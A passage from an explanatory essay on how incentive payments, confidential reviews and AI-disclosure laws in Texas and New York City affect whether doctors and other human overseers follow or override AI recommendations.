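Suppose the company wants her to recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. At 50%, she needs an extra incentive worth $1,000 to take the risk. Either a $2,000 bonus for success or a $2,000 payment after failure would provide it, because each has a 50% chance of being paid. But she also recommends projects she is more confident about. If her confidence is spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the projects she recommends succeed 65% of the time. The success bonus costs the company an average of $1,300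 per recommendation, and the failure payment only $700.

Most of the success bonus goes to projects she would have recommended anyway. The failure payment goes more often to the doubtful projects she needed encouragement to recommend. As alternatives to cash, Lukyanov and colleagues suggest a guarantee of continued employment, or a promise not to reduce someone's responsibilities because an approved project failed. An evaluation could also record whether the decision was defensible when the adviser made it.

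The company should not remove all of her excess caution. Near the ideal threshold, the projects she still declines are worth almost nothing to the company, while the payments that would change her mind are not negligible.

Lukyanov and colleagues also examine an internal review that can stop bad projects before launch. If outsiders learn of the veto, it harms the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch would. If the company keeps it confidential, outsiders cannot tell a vetoed project from a safe recommendation, so the adviser needs less compensation for taking risks. Similarly, a hospital could let a senior colleague confidentially review a doctor's plan to override an AI in favour of an unusual treatment.

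These remedies suit an overseer who is too cautious. Lukyanov and colleagues note that advisers who know their own ability may take too many risks instead of too few. Weitzner's forecasters know their own ability and override too often, so protecting them after failed overrides would make their decisions worse. An employer needs to know whether its overseers are too cautious or override too often before choosing between protection and a penalty.

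### Laws that make AI use visible

Some laws require overseers or their employers to tell people that they use AI. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's medical record, if they meet several conditions. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, lists these conditions: practitioners must act within their licence, use the AI only in ways the law permits, review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Violations can lead to fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licence.

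The law took effect on 1 September 2025 (Pierce, 2025, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*). A second Texas law, House Bill 149, followed on 1 January 2026 and also requires health care providers to inform patients about AI. TMLT describes both laws as in effect.

The New York City hiring rule that Li and colleagues cite, section 20-871 of the city's Administrative Code, likewise requires notice to candidates.

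Under both rules, patients and candidates learn that the doctor or recruiter uses an AI, but not whether she followed its recommendation, which is the information that distorts decisions in the models of Weitzner and of Li and colleagues. If an AI runs on every scan in a hospital, every radiologist there makes the same disclosure, so patients learn nothing from it about how the radiologists differ in skill.

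The risk is greater where doctors can choose whether to consult an AI, because only those who consult one have to say so. If patients think less of doctors who need help, this duty to disclose gives doctors a reason not to consult the AI, much as Dai and Singh's skilled experts skip a useful test.

There are reasons to disclose AI use regardless of how disclosure affects accuracy. Patients have an interest in knowing how someone reached a decision about their body. A patient who knows an AI was involved can ask whether the doctor checked its advice, or seek a second opinion. A rejected candidate who knows what a tool assesses has a better chance of noticing an unfair criterion and challenging it. Disclosure may also help the public and regulators discover that a tool fails for certain groups, which no individual user would notice.

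Similarly, complete records help the hospital find missed diagnoses and notice when an AI starts to fail.

A hospital can get most of these benefits while keeping override rates out of promotion decisions. It can tell every patient that it uses AI and give its safety team the full log, while showing the department head only results. But it probably can't keep the log from a court, so a radiologist who follows the AI because she fears a lawsuit would gain little from a promise that her department head will never see her overrides.
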